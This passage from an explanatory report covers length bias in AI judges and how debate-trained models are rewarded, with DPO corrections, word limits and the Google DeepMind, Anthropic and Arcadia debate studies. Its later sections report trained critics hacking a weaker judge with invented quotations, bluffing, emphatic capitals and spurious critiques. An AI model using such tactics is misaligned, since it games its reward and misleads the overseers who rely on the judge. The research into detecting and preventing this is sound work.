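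This objective has the same form as the evaluators' regressions, with *u* as the quality term and α as the length coefficient. The policy only has to learn the part of the verdicts that the length term does not explain. The length term is used in training but not when Bob writes a new critique.

The extra term, or margin, changes how much Bob learns from each pair. Suppose the winning critique has 300 words and the losing one has 100, and α is the 0.4 log-odds per 100 words from the earlier example. The margin is then 0.8. The strength of the update is proportional to

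$$\frac{1}{1+e^{u+\text{margin}}}$$

At the start of training, *u* is zero, so plain DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.50. The margin lowers this pair's weight to 0.31. If the shorter critique had won, the margin would have been −0.8 and the weight 0.69.

These weights cancel the judge's bias when α is correct. Suppose two critiques are equally good and the judge picks the longer one 69% of the time, as a length bias of 0.8 log-odds implies. In 100 such pairs, 69 updates with a weight of 0.31 favour the longer text and 31 updates with a weight of 0.69 favour the shorter one, so the totals are equal. Under plain DPO, all the updates have the same weight, so the longer text gains.

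### Early results with small models

Park and colleagues tested the method on Pythia 2.8B, a small open language model, using two sets of human preferences, one about chatbot conversations and one about summaries of Reddit posts. The preferred texts were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 80 tokens against 76 in the conversations and 38 against 35 in the summaries. After plain DPO, the models wrote about twice as much as the texts in the data. With a length penalty, their outputs stayed close to the length they had been before DPO.

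GPT-4 compared the models' texts with the preferred texts in the data. At the same β, the length penalty raised the win rate slightly in conversations and lowered it slightly in summaries, and neither change was statistically significant. The penalty produced large gains over models that wrote equally short texts without it. Those models needed a β of 0.5 to write short texts, which also stopped the policy from changing in other ways. Models with the penalty wrote about as briefly at a much lower β, and their win rates were nearly 20% higher in conversations and nearly 15% higher in summaries.

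The length penalty also changed the course of training. In conversations, plain DPO almost doubled the length of the answers within the first tenth of a pass through the data. Its win rate peaked at that point, while length and distance from the reference model kept growing. With a length penalty, the win rate rose steadily over two passes and ended higher, with answers about half as long. Park and colleagues suggest that plain DPO quickly learned to exploit length and then failed to learn subtler features of good answers. A smaller trial with another model, Phi-2, showed almost no benefit. The model scored 6.50 on a conversation benchmark with the length penalty and 6.48 without it.

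### Variants that equalize length

Some variants of DPO deal with a length effect in the objective itself. *SteadyThought* (2026) points out that *u* depends on the lengths of the two texts, because a text's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. In a long text, small changes in the probability of each token add up to a large change in *u*.

**SimPO** divides by length and drops the reference model. Its version of *u* is

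$$\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l\mid x)-m$$

The target margin *m* is the same for every pair, so it does not correct for differences in length.

**SamPO** keeps the reference model but uses the same number of tokens from each text. If the winner has 300 tokens and the loser has 100, it picks 100 positions at random from each and adds up the changes in log-probability at only those positions, as *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) describes.

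LD-DPO splits the longer text at the length of the shorter one and gives the excess a lower weight. In *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025), the best weight found in a hyperparameter search was 0.3.

None of the three objectives has a term for the judge's preference for length. If the judge picks Bob's critique because it is longer, the data still record it as the winner, and all three train him to write similar critiques.

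### A comparison on human judgments

In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) compared a length penalty, SamPO and their own method, BA-DPO, on 30,847 judgments by 227 people. When one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, people chose the longer one 73% of the time. For such pairs, BA-DPO adds a bias term to *u* and learns its size during training.

Besides length, they measured how well each policy's implicit reward predicted people's choices. The "length gap" in the table is the reward's accuracy on pairs with very different lengths minus its accuracy on the other pairs, in percentage points. A large positive gap suggests that the policy has learned the preference for long answers.

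| Training method | Tokens, Qwen 0.5B | Length gap | Tokens, Llama 8B | Length gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 289 | – | 310 | – |
| Plain DPO | 385 | +12.6 | 378 | +9.5 |
| Length cost of 0.005 | 311 | −4.0 | 317 | −3.8 |
| SamPO | 421 | +8.8 | 383 | +6.1 |
| BA-DPO | 341 | +1.9 | 344 | +3.4 |

SamPO did not make answers shorter than plain DPO did, and with the smaller model it made them clearly longer. This is consistent with the point that equalizing token counts leaves people's preference for length in the data. SamPO can also make answers too short. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, which used preference pairs to update a model's factual knowledge, SamPO's outputs shrank to two words, although it scored higher than plain DPO on questions about short stories (57.3 versus 54.6).

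The length penalty removed most of the lengthening, but Ferrara and colleagues consider it an overcorrection, because the negative gap shows that the policy now favoured the shorter answer when two answers differed greatly in length. A gap of zero is not necessarily right either, since longer answers are sometimes better.

With the length penalty raised to 0.02 per token, the smaller model's answers collapsed to 138 tokens, and a reward model scored them below the starting model's answers. The share of answers with Markdown formatting, adjusted for length, was 70%, compared with 62% under plain DPO. The collapse is unsurprising because this penalty attributes 2 log-odds to every 100 extra tokens, while people's whole preference for the much longer answer was only about 1 log-odds.

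The right coefficient on the length term varies widely between datasets. *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization* used 0.003, chosen by a search, while Park and colleagues used 0.01 for conversations and 0.05 for summaries, which are much shorter. A fixed coefficient also assumes that length has a linear effect, an assumption Zhao and colleagues criticize.

BA-DPO learns the size of the length term, so nobody has to choose it by hand, and its gap was the closest to zero. However, its designers ran the comparison and reported only two strengths for the length cost, so a lower one might have done as well. Learning the size also does not separate length from quality. Ferrara and colleagues prove that when everyone shares a preference, people's choices cannot show how much of it is bias and how much reflects real quality. In their runs, the bias term settled at about 0.8 for the smaller model,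 but a different split between the bias term and the policy would have fitted the choices equally well.

### Debaters trained with a form of DPO

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters on difficult multiple-choice questions about short stories. One debater defended the correct answer and the other defended the most tempting wrong one. Both could read the story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted, each marked as genuine or not. Each debater wrote an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a second speech after reading both openings.

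The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts from earlier debates and used it as the judge. It gave a probability that each side was right. The fine-tuning made these probabilities more accurate and was meant to reduce the judge's tendency to agree with whoever was speaking.

The debaters were copies of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. They first learned to imitate debate speeches by people and GPT-4. To make pairs for DPO, the researchers had one debater write two versions of each speech and continued the debate from both. This gave four complete debates and three pairs of speeches. Each speech's score was the judge's average confidence in that debater's side across the debates containing it.

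Plain DPO would use only which speech scored higher. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference. If two speeches for the same side have scores *C*₁ and *C*₂, the probability that the first is better is set to

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-7(C_1-C_2)}}$$

and the loss is the cross-entropy between this target and the policy's own preference:

$$\mathcal L=-P\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}-(1-P)\log\frac{1}{1+e^{u}}$$

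Here *u* compares the first speech with the second. The full loss also has a small term that encourages the model to write the better speech. With scores of 0.8 and 0.6, the target is 80%, compared with 100% in plain DPO. In a trial round, debaters trained this way beat debaters trained with plain DPO.

The researchers ran two rounds, each adding 7,512 pairs from 1,252 questions. The final debaters won 67% of debates against the other versions from training, compared with 31% for the model before DPO. On 433 test questions, the judge's accuracy was 4 percentage points higher with the final debaters than with the earlier ones, a rise that is very unlikely to be due to chance. No part of the reward, including the judge's confidence, used the correct answers.

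To see whether the opponent mattered, they also trained "consultants", which argue unopposed for an assigned answer that is correct half the time. After training, consultants persuaded the judge in 50% of cases, up from 36%, but the judge became no more accurate. Their speeches contained 70% fewer quoted words than before training, while the debaters' contained 96% more. Debaters who did well with the trained judge also did well with an untrained GPT-4o judge, but this was much less true of consultants. This is some evidence that having an opponent discourages arguments that work only on one judge.

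However, the opponent's replies seem to have contributed little. Averaged over training, the judge was right 77% of the time in debates and 75% of the time when it read two consultants, one for each answer, who had not seen each other's speeches. The judge was equally accurate in debates with only one speech per side, which leave no room for a reply. These results give little support to the idea that a debater could make style correction unnecessary by pointing out an opponent's padding.

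The experiment also provides little evidence about verbosity. The researchers prompted the debaters to be concise but set no word limit, and they tracked quotation rather than length. Most of the speeches they printed, from before and after training, break off mid-sentence, which suggests a cap on generation cut them short. Several repeat a conclusion to fill the remaining space. Such a cap would have left the debaters little room to become more verbose, whatever the judge preferred.

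### Where a length term would go

The following is an illustration. Arnesen and colleagues tested nothing like it.

A trainer could correct the scores before calculating the target, by subtracting the effect of length from the judge's log-odds and converting the result back into a probability. Alternatively, the trainer could leave the target alone and replace *u* in the loss with

$$u+\alpha(|y_1|-|y_2|)$$

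The loss is lowest when this sum equals 7(*C*₁ − *C*₂), so the policy learns

$$u=7(C_1-C_2)-\alpha(|y_1|-|y_2|)$$

This is equivalent to subtracting α/7 from the judge's confidence for each token. The margin therefore acts like the fixed penalty per word discussed earlier, whereas in ordinary DPO it acts like a correction in log-odds.

The table applies both methods to the invented judge who adds 0.4 log-odds per 100 words. Bob's short critique gives him a 50% chance of winning, and he can lengthen it in two ways. The margin is 0.7 per 100 words, equivalent to a penalty of 0.10 on the judge's confidence. Each figure is the preference for the longer version that Bob would learn if training fitted the target exactly.

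| Longer version | No length term | Corrected scores | Margin in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 words of padding | 87% | 50% | 45% |
| 200 useful words | 89% | 73% | 67% |

Both methods remove the reward for padding and keep some reward for the explanation about the lodge. In a one-sided debate, the margin would discourage useful explanations, as that penalty does. Correcting the scores avoids this problem.

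Pairs suit debate because both speeches defend the same side at the same point, so the trainer compares critiques with critiques and never has to decide how much longer a solution should be than a critique. But if nearly every speech reaches the same cap, as the printed ones seem to, the speeches in a pair barely differ in length and both corrections have almost no effect. The trainer would then need to measure repetition or another feature that still varies.

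### What fixed pairs leave out

A fixed set of pairs contains texts written before the correction took effect, so it cannot show what Bob will write afterwards. In single models, Park and colleagues found that implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the texts in the data, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in implicit reward on texts the trained policies wrote themselves. The bias remained even with a length penalty. Part of this is arithmetic, because a policy tends to write tokens that training has made more likely, so its longer texts accumulate more implicit reward. Still, a trainer who looked only at the data would have wrongly concluded that length had stopped mattering.

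Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) prove a more general limit in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They construct four cases that differ only in the starting policy, so every score calculated on a fixed dataset is the same in all four. Yet the same correction succeeds cleanly in one case, improves the policy but adds a new bias in another, and fails to improve the policy or harms it in the other two. Even knowing the true quality of every text in the dataset would not distinguish the cases. The trainer has to examine what the policies write with and without the correction.

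They also saw such a shift in practice, in one model trained by reinforcement learning. With a length penalty, the model's answers shortened from 204 tokens to 170, its expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty barely changed its confidence or accuracy. A length correction could likewise lead Bob to make short, overconfident objections, and pairs of his old critiques might contain few such objections.

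In a debate, the opponent's side of each pair goes out of date too. Suppose the correction teaches Alice to cut her case for Alaska from 600 words to 200. Bob must now attack a text with fewer details, and the critiques that won against her old proposals may no longer work. The judge's sensitivity to length may also differ in shorter debates, and the old pairs contain no information about either change.

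Generating new pairs during training would reduce the problem. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes a single-model method that repeats length-regularized DPO with new preferences from a reward model. Arnesen and colleagues generated new debates once, after the first round, but combined them with the old pairs and restarted training from the pre-DPO model. If they had used a length correction, half the pairs would still have come from debaters that had not adapted to it. The trainer would do better to give the newest debates more weight and repeat the padding experiment on them.

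## Debate training runs with and without limits on length

No published training run appears to have rewarded debaters with a style-adjusted verdict, or with the quality head of a two-head judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) name three projects that trained debaters: those of Arnesen and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues, and Wells and colleagues. Neither these projects nor a 2023 Anthropic project corrected verdicts for length. Kenton and colleagues' study at Google DeepMind, published in August 2026, came closest to testing a style-adjusted reward. It kept the ordinary verdict and added a penalty for long critiques.

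### How Google DeepMind trained its debaters

Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to play both Alice and Bob, using mathematics problems resembling those in the AIME competition. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether Alice's final answer was correct and was not trained during the run. Working alone, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems. The debater started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The researchers wanted the judge to be weaker than the debater because they think developers may use an older model to judge the training of its successor.

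Alice's reward was *r*, her share of the judge's eight votes, and Bob's was 1 − *r*. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

Each run set a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words on Bob's critique. His prompt told him not to exceed it, and his reward fell in proportion to any excess:

$$R_{\text{Bob}}=1-r-c\,\max(0,\;\text{words}-\text{limit})$$

Here *c* is the penalty for each excess word. The limit covered only the text the judge could read, so Bob could reason at any length in a hidden section beforehand.

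For each problem, the training procedure chose one turn at random, held the earlier text fixed and sampled several versions of that turn. It therefore compared each of Bob's critiques with other critiques of the same solution, so a length correction could be based on comparable texts.

### Accuracy and judge reliability

The researchers compared debate with two ways of training Alice alone. In one, the same judge read her solution without a critique. In the other, a program checked her final answer against the correct one, and her performance after this training is a rough upper limit on what training with a judge can achieve. The figures are for held-out problems.

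| Source of Alice's reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reads her solution only | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Judge reads her solution and Bob's critique | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Program checks the true answer | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Debate raised peak accuracy by 2.1 points, which is 45% of the gap between the judge-only runs and the run with true answers. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak. They warn that this probability is too high, because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

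They consider the later part of training more important than peak accuracy. In the judge-only runs, Alice's accuracy fell after its peak while her reward kept rising. In debate, her accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there. Debate is most needed where nobody has true answers. A trainer could not tell when accuracy had peaked in those cases, and would need a method that keeps working if training goes on too long.

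To follow the judge's reliability, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{AD-BC}{\sqrt{(A+B)(C+D)(A+C)(B+D)}}$$

*A* is the number of correct answers that the judge accepts, and *B* is the number that it rejects. *C* and *D* are the same counts for wrong answers. A judge that is always right has an MCC of 1, and one that guesses has an MCC of about 0.

MCC can fall sharply while the share of right verdicts falls only slightly. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 70 of those and 10 of the 25 wrong ones. The judge is right 85% of the time and has an MCC of 0.58. If Alice then learns to sound more convincing, and the judge accepts 74 correct solutions and 20 wrong ones, it is right 79% of the time, but its MCC is 0.34. MCC also falls when a critic persuades the judge to reject correct solutions, so it can reveal hacking by either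 debater.

In the judge-only runs, MCC fell steadily, and the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. In debate, MCC held steady for much longer. Part of this difference may come from slower training. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions, so she had changed less after the same number of steps. Slower training is a weaker explanation for the higher peak in MCC under debate. Kenton and colleagues also played versions of Alice and Bob against slightly earlier and later opponents. Alice stopped clearly improving at about 40% of the run and Bob at about 25%.

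Kenton and colleagues also found that when a program checked the true answer, Alice's reward was much higher on training problems than on new ones. The gap was much smaller when a judge set the reward, and training on only a fifth of the problems made this contrast larger. They suggest that a judge's errors may be much the same on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific. A preference for long critiques is probably such an error. If so, a Bob who learned to pad on one set of problems would also pad on problems he had never seen.

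Kenton and colleagues repeated the comparison with the weakened judge described earlier. Its MCC was least stable when there was no critique. When Alice could reply to Bob, her accuracy nearly matched what she reached with the standard judge and no reply. In those debates, the weakened judge's MCC started lower but fell at about the same rate as the standard judge's, and they infer that the rate of decline may matter more than the starting level. By the same reasoning, a style correction that makes verdicts more accurate at the start of training may be worth less than one that stops them from getting worse.

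### What happened without a limit

In the preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob won almost every debate. Alice's accuracy also collapsed in these runs, as Kenton and colleagues report in a blog post about the study. They think that debate training with current models by default produces a critic that hacks the judge, unless the trainer restricts the players.

This is the only direct evidence that a length limit prevents harm in debate training. It is suggestive, but the researchers describe these runs in a few sentences and don't give accuracy curves or the number of runs. The comparison between 72.6% and 74.7% doesn't test the effect of a limit, because all four debate runs had one and the judge-only runs had no critic to limit.

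The runs also tested the prompt and the penalty only together, but another result from the study suggests that the prompt alone would not have been enough. Bob's usual prompt told him to confirm Alice's solution if it was correct. Early in training he often did, but by the end he rarely did, because agreeing with her earned him little reward. If long critiques win more votes, Bob would probably learn to ignore a word limit in the same way unless he was penalized for breaking it. The prompts also told him to find a single decisive error and leave out minor ones, so the runs tested short critiques that were supposed to make one point. A 150-word limit might work less well for a critic who is allowed to list ten errors.

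The 74.7% figure pools one run at each of the three limits with a fourth run that used a different prompt for Bob. Kenton and colleagues checked that the individual runs had similar dynamics and peaks, so any limit in this range seems to have worked. With so few runs, a difference of a point or two between 50 and 150 words would be hard to see. One sign that the limit's size matters is that Bob occasionally dominated the game at 150 words, although Alice's accuracy stayed stable.

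Testing whether a style-adjusted verdict could replace the length limit would require removing the limit and correcting the votes instead. Eight votes would probably be too few for this correction. Suppose Bob's critique deserves 2 log-odds on merit and its length adds 4. The judge then votes for him more than 99% of the time, so he nearly always wins 8–0. Smoothed with half a vote for each side, as before, that result gives 2.83 log-odds instead of 6. Subtracting the true length effect of 4 leaves −1.17, or a 24% chance of winning, although merit alone would give him 88%. A worthless critique of the same length would usually get the same eight votes and the same corrected reward.

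The correction thus fails where the judge's bias is strongest, even if its coefficient is right. The trainer could use the judge's token probabilities, which can still vary when all eight votes go to the same debater, or take many more votes. The trainer could also keep a loose word limit, so that debates stay close enough for the votes to split, and correct for length below that limit.

### Judges differ in how much they favour length

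How badly a run without length limits goes should depend on the judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave AI judges pairs of single answers, one of them expanded with filler. Llama and two models listed as Pro and Flash, presumably Google's Gemini models, preferred the longer version, with bias scores from +0.24 to +0.44. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude leaned towards the shorter version at −0.12. When the longer answer was complete and the shorter one was cut off, every judge chose the longer one at least 88% of the time. If Flash Lite resembles Flash, the judge Kenton and colleagues used strongly favours longer answers. With a judge like Claude, Bob might gain little from padding, and subtracting a length coefficient estimated on Flash Lite would penalise him for explaining.

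The bias also affects debaters who are not in training. In early experiments for *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the researchers could not tell whether a new prompt had improved the debaters or whether the judge merely liked the longer arguments it produced. They ran a tournament between debaters told to write 100, 200 or 300 words and found that judges favoured longer arguments even when these were worse, so the researchers set a strict word limit.

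However, a word limit does not make every judge reliable. Carro and colleagues told untrained debaters to write at most 100 words per turn. Reading the debates raised the accuracy of human judges from 41% to 58%. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% when it judged without an assigned prior belief, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

### What a limit costs

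Kenton and colleagues make both the case for word limits and the main case against them. In favour of limits, they note that after training they keep only Alice's first answer and discard the rest of the debate, so it doesn't matter whether Bob writes well, or even truthfully, as long as his critiques make Alice's reward more accurate. They compare him to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whatever the truth. On this view, a crude limit is acceptable if it keeps the verdicts reliable.

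But if the limit stops Bob from making a substantive critique, the judge may miss a subtle flaw in Alice's solution and reward her. Kenton and colleagues say their limits kept Bob from explaining some errors in enough depth, even where a longer explanation might have helped the judge. They call for less restrictive ways of balancing the game, or for judges strong enough to do without them.

One of their transcripts shows how much a debater can say under a length limit. Alice had to find the smallest possible value of an expression in three positive numbers. She reduced the problem to a cubic equation whose solutions had to be those three numbers, and took her answer from the point where the equation seemed to reach its limit. Bob replied in about 70 words that the equation has only one real solution at that point, so no such three numbers exist. He was right, and the judge ruled against Alice,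 but Bob did not show why there was only one solution, so the judge had to check this for itself. A judge that could not do the algebra would have needed a longer critique or had to take Bob's word for it.

The similar results at 50, 100 and 150 words are some evidence that the limits did little harm on these problems. If many good critiques needed more than 50 words, tripling the limit should have helped. But a higher limit also gives Bob more room to exploit the judge, and the two effects could have cancelled out. Debate also levelled off 2.6 points below the run with true answers. Kenton and colleagues don't know why, but one possible reason is that the critiques were too short.

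An experiment with untrained debaters suggests that arguments can be too short as well as too long. *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025) varied the word limit from 30 to 300 and measured how often, and how confidently, judges fell for a persuasive wrong answer. For most models, this was least common at 90 to 120 words. Above that, Mistral 7B got worse again, Phi-4 stayed fairly steady, and two other models got mildly worse by 300 words. The best range for these short questions may be far too low for a disputed proof or a long research report.

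*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes another problem with a penalty that starts at the first word. In that experiment with human debaters, the judge lost 0.05 points for every turn. The researchers did not penalize the debaters for length because they feared that a debater who expected to lose would try to lose faster, perhaps by making a worse argument. Kenton and colleagues' penalty avoids this problem because Bob gains nothing by writing less than the limit.

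Kenton and colleagues also tried restricting Alice, in runs without a critic. She had to write her solution as numbered steps, each with a maximum number of characters, so that the judge could check it more easily in small pieces. She lost reward for breaking the format. Her accuracy peaked lower than in the ordinary judge-only runs and then fell faster. They speculate that keeping to the format took capacity away from the mathematics. The experiment changed the format and the length together, so it's unclear which lowered her accuracy. Still, the result is a reason to be more careful about limiting Alice than Bob, because her text contains the answer and his isn't kept.

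### Runs with no length term in the reward

Wells and colleagues trained a proposer and a critic on mathematics with a weaker AI judge and no length term in the reward. They capped the debaters' output at 768 tokens, which is more than 500 words and several times the longest limit in the Google DeepMind runs. According to Kenton and colleagues, the proposer's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious critiques, and the judge became less reliable. They add that the debater, a Qwen model, could already solve most of these easier problems, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues used the cap to handicap it.

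Alice can improve while the judge gets worse because her solutions compete with one another. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of her correct solutions and 50% of her wrong ones, and Bob's harsher critiques reduce these figures to 45% and 10%. The judge now rejects most correct solutions, but a correct one still earns 0.35 more on average than a wrong one, so Alice learns to prefer correct solutions.

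A length bias in Bob's favour may do Alice little harm if padding lowers the scores of all her solutions by a similar amount. It becomes a problem when Bob wins nearly every debate whatever she writes, because her rare wins then depend more on chance or her own tricks than on correct answers. This may be why her accuracy collapsed in the preliminary Google DeepMind runs but not in those of Wells and colleagues.

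In the 2023 project at Anthropic, researchers trained versions of Claude 2 to argue for one of two answers to a question about a passage. The judge could not read the passage, but it saw the debaters' quotations, each marked as verified or unverified. The two debaters wrote at the same time, so neither saw the other's argument. The researchers did not limit how much a debater could quote. They planned to add a penalty if quotation rose sharply, but it stayed roughly constant and they did not need one.

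The judge was also trained during the run, using the true answers. Its accuracy on 500 held-out questions rose from 73.1% at the start to 74.7% after 25 steps and 77.7% after 50. A judge that saw only the questions and answers stayed at about 67%, even with training.

The stable amount of quotation is weak evidence that debaters do not need a length term. Quotation is only part of an argument's length, and the update does not report the rest. The run was also short, and training a judge on true answers discourages any preference for length that leads to wrong verdicts. By contrast, Bob's judge at Google DeepMind was not trained, and Bob wrote after reading Alice's solution, an advantage neither debater had at Anthropic.

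Anthropic's reward would still be easy to correct for length. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and the difference between the logits for two answers equals the log-odds of choosing one over the other. Each debater's reward was the judge's logit for its own answer minus the logit for its opponent's. If the judge thought Bob's answer 65% likely, Bob received 0.62 and Alice received −0.62. A trainer could subtract the estimated length effect directly, without smoothing votes or converting the result back to a probability. At first, the researchers also added a preference model's score to each debater's reward, but they later found they could leave it out. A trainer who kept it would have to correct it separately, since preference models often favour length too.

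### Testing a corrected verdict without training

Training debaters is expensive. In 2026, Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, proposed a cheaper method called best-of-*N* selection, in which the debaters write many texts and a selection rule favours those that do best with the judge. The model does not change, but stricter selection imitates the pressure of training.

For each question, one model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of every solution and 20 rebuttals of every critique. The judge answered whether the solution was correct with a single word, and the researchers read off the probability it gave to "yes". They then calculated what would happen if each debater drew *n* texts at random from its pool and used the best. If the texts are ranked from 1 (worst) to *N* (best), the text with rank *k* has a probability of

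$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^{n}-\left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^{n}$$

With a pool of 50 critiques and *n* = 10, the top critique has an 18% chance of selection, while the bottom 25 together have about 0.1%. The calculation starts with the critic's selection. Each solution then gets its average score against the selected critiques, and the proposer selects among solutions based on these scores. The critic's selection therefore influences the proposer's, as in training.

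The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debaters and a Qwen model as the judge, with 28 questions about programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. On the programming questions, selecting solutions that pleased the judge lowered accuracy. Adding a critique reversed this, and a rebuttal raised accuracy further. On the formal proofs, a critique helped but a rebuttal made the results worse.

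Arcadia Alignment also checked whether debate helped only because it used more text. The researchers removed the critic and gave the proposer a thinking budget as long as the longest critique and rebuttal combined. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, but the extra thinking did better on the proofs. This control equalizes the computation spent on an answer, but it cannot show whether the judge favoured longer critiques, which would require comparing critiques of different lengths.

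The method could be adapted to test a style-adjusted verdict, although Arcadia Alignment did not do so. Writing the texts costs about $500 a question, while judging them costs about $3. Once the trainer has the judge's scores, it can subtract a penalty for length from each critique's log-odds, rank the critiques again, and see which ones would now win, all without calling any model. The table gives an invented example with three critiques of the same wrong solution and a judge that adds 0.4 log-odds per 100 words.

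| Bob's critique | Judge's log-odds for Bob | After subtracting 0.4 per 100 words | After subtracting 0.7 per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 words that name the error | 0.80 | 0.60 | **0.45** |
| 150 words that explain it | 1.40 | **0.80** | 0.35 |
| 300 words, mostly repetition | **1.50** | 0.30 | −0.60 |

Selection favours the padded critique without a correction, the full explanation with the right coefficient, and the bare assertion when the coefficient is too high. Repeating this for hundreds of critiques and a range of coefficients would show at which coefficients Bob starts to pad and at which he stops explaining. The trainer would have to ask Bob for critiques of very different lengths, because it can select only from the ones he writes.

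Alice's accuracy would be a poor measure in such a test. Gould and colleagues found that selecting the strongest critiques rather than random ones made no significant difference to her accuracy, so a small change in how critiques are ranked probably would not either. The length of the selected critiques and the judge's error rate should show the effect more clearly.

This null result also affects whether Bob needs a length correction. If a prompted critic is good enough, the trainer could leave it untrained, so that it never learns to pad, and would mainly have to watch for padding by Alice. But in preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, debates with a frozen critic did no better than training with the judge alone, and they concluded that Bob must learn alongside Alice. The two studies used different tasks, models and methods, and Gould and colleagues say that stronger pressure on the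 proposer might reveal a benefit from a stronger critic.

Selection also does not reproduce some effects of training. It cannot find texts that the original model would almost never write, such as a 2,000-word critique. Each question has its own pool, so selection cannot show a trick that Bob learns on one question and carries over to others. The judge has to answer in a single word, because sampling a reasoning judge a few times would leave many texts tied.

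The critics in these experiments had no hidden reasoning either, so they worked out their objections in front of the judge. In one published example, Alice gave a formula for the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a branching network. In the critique that persuaded the judge, which runs to about 300 words, Bob tries two cases where the formula works before finding one where it fails. He objects that the formula gives 6 in this case when the right answer is 4. The right answer is actually 5, so his objection holds despite the arithmetic error. A length penalty in this set-up would have discouraged Bob from searching for the failing case. With hidden reasoning, as at Google DeepMind, he could search in private and give the judge only the result, which would fit easily into 50 words.

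### A length term in cooperative debate

Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MADA-RL*, put a length term into a critic's reward, but in a debate that nobody tries to win. Several small models, called generators, first answer a mathematics problem. The critics read these answers, and each writes an answer of its own. There is no judge, because a program compares every answer with the true one. A critic's reward is 2 for a correct answer plus a length term based on

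$$\lambda=0.5-\frac{\text{length}-\text{shortest}}{\text{longest}-\text{shortest}}$$

where the shortest and longest are among the answers sampled for the same problem. A correct answer receives λ in full. A wrong answer receives it only when it is negative, so that the model cannot gain by writing short wrong answers. A correct answer therefore earns between 1.5 and 2.5 and a wrong one between −0.5 and 0, and no amount of brevity can make a wrong answer score higher than a correct one.

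Pulici and colleagues reduce this reward by twice the share of generators that were right, so that critics learn most from problems the generators got wrong. This gives the length term more influence on easy problems. If every generator was right, a correct critic's reward is just λ, and training discourages its answer if it is longer than the midpoint between the shortest and longest answers. The system trained this way averaged 41.9% on five mathematics tests, compared with 39.9% for the model it started from.

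Correctness is guaranteed to outweigh length only if the trainer has the true answer. In a debate before a judge, the trainer would have to replace correctness with the verdict, which padding can change. Suppose padding raises Bob's share of the votes from 30% to 80%. The reward doubles that 0.5 gain to 1.0, which equals the difference in length penalty between the shortest and longest critiques in his group, so Bob would lose nothing by writing the longest one.

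## What the trained models' texts show about style

A word limit doesn't restrict how Bob uses the words he is allowed. If he can no longer win by writing more, he may turn to capital letters, harsh language or invented quotations, which take little space. Critics trained under word limits used all three, but it is less clear whether the limits caused this.

### How critics wrote under a word limit

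Kenton and colleagues describe two kinds of critique that Bob relied on with the standard judge by late in training. In one, he pointed out steps that Alice had actually skipped or claims she had not justified, and the judge found these critiques convincing. In the other, he quibbled over the wording of the problem, such as whether its numbers had to be real. The quibbles sometimes won him a few of the eight votes but rarely a majority. With a limit of 150 words, he also became more aggressive and used bold type and emphatic language.

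Bob's critiques were worse with the deliberately weakened judge. Most were bluffs. He made up quotations or accused Alice of misreading the problem, and he put his claims in bold and capitals. The real errors he found were nearly always copying mistakes. In their blog post, Kenton and colleagues add that Bob would demand a ruling against Alice because of a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw", which they think was probably an attempt to hack the judge.

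The prompts did little to prevent this. After training, Bob wrote the same kinds of critique whether he was prompted to confirm correct solutions or to give the strongest evidence against Alice. The judge's prompt included an instruction to ignore persuasive language and a warning that Bob had instructions to find flaws even in correct solutions, but Bob still became emphatic. Either the warnings did not work fully, or emphasis did not lower his reward, so training did not remove it.

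### A false critique and a true one

Kenton and colleagues print five sample transcripts, three of which include a critique. In one, from 60% of the way through training, the problem gives three expressions: log₂ *x*, 1 + log₄ *x* and log₈ 4*x*. It asks which values of *x* make them consecutive terms of a geometric sequence, where each term is the previous one multiplied by a fixed ratio. Alice writes *y* for log₂ *x*, which turns the terms into *y*, 1 + *y*/2 and (2 + *y*)/3. The square of the middle term must equal the product of the other two:

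$$\left(1+\frac{y}{2}\right)^2=\frac{y(2+y)}{3}$$

This simplifies to *y*² − 4*y* − 12 = 0, so *y* is 6 or −2, and *x* is 64 or 1/4. Alice had said that her rule applies only when the first term is not zero, so she checks a first term of zero separately. It gives the terms 0, 1 and 2/3, which do not form a geometric sequence, so her answer is right.

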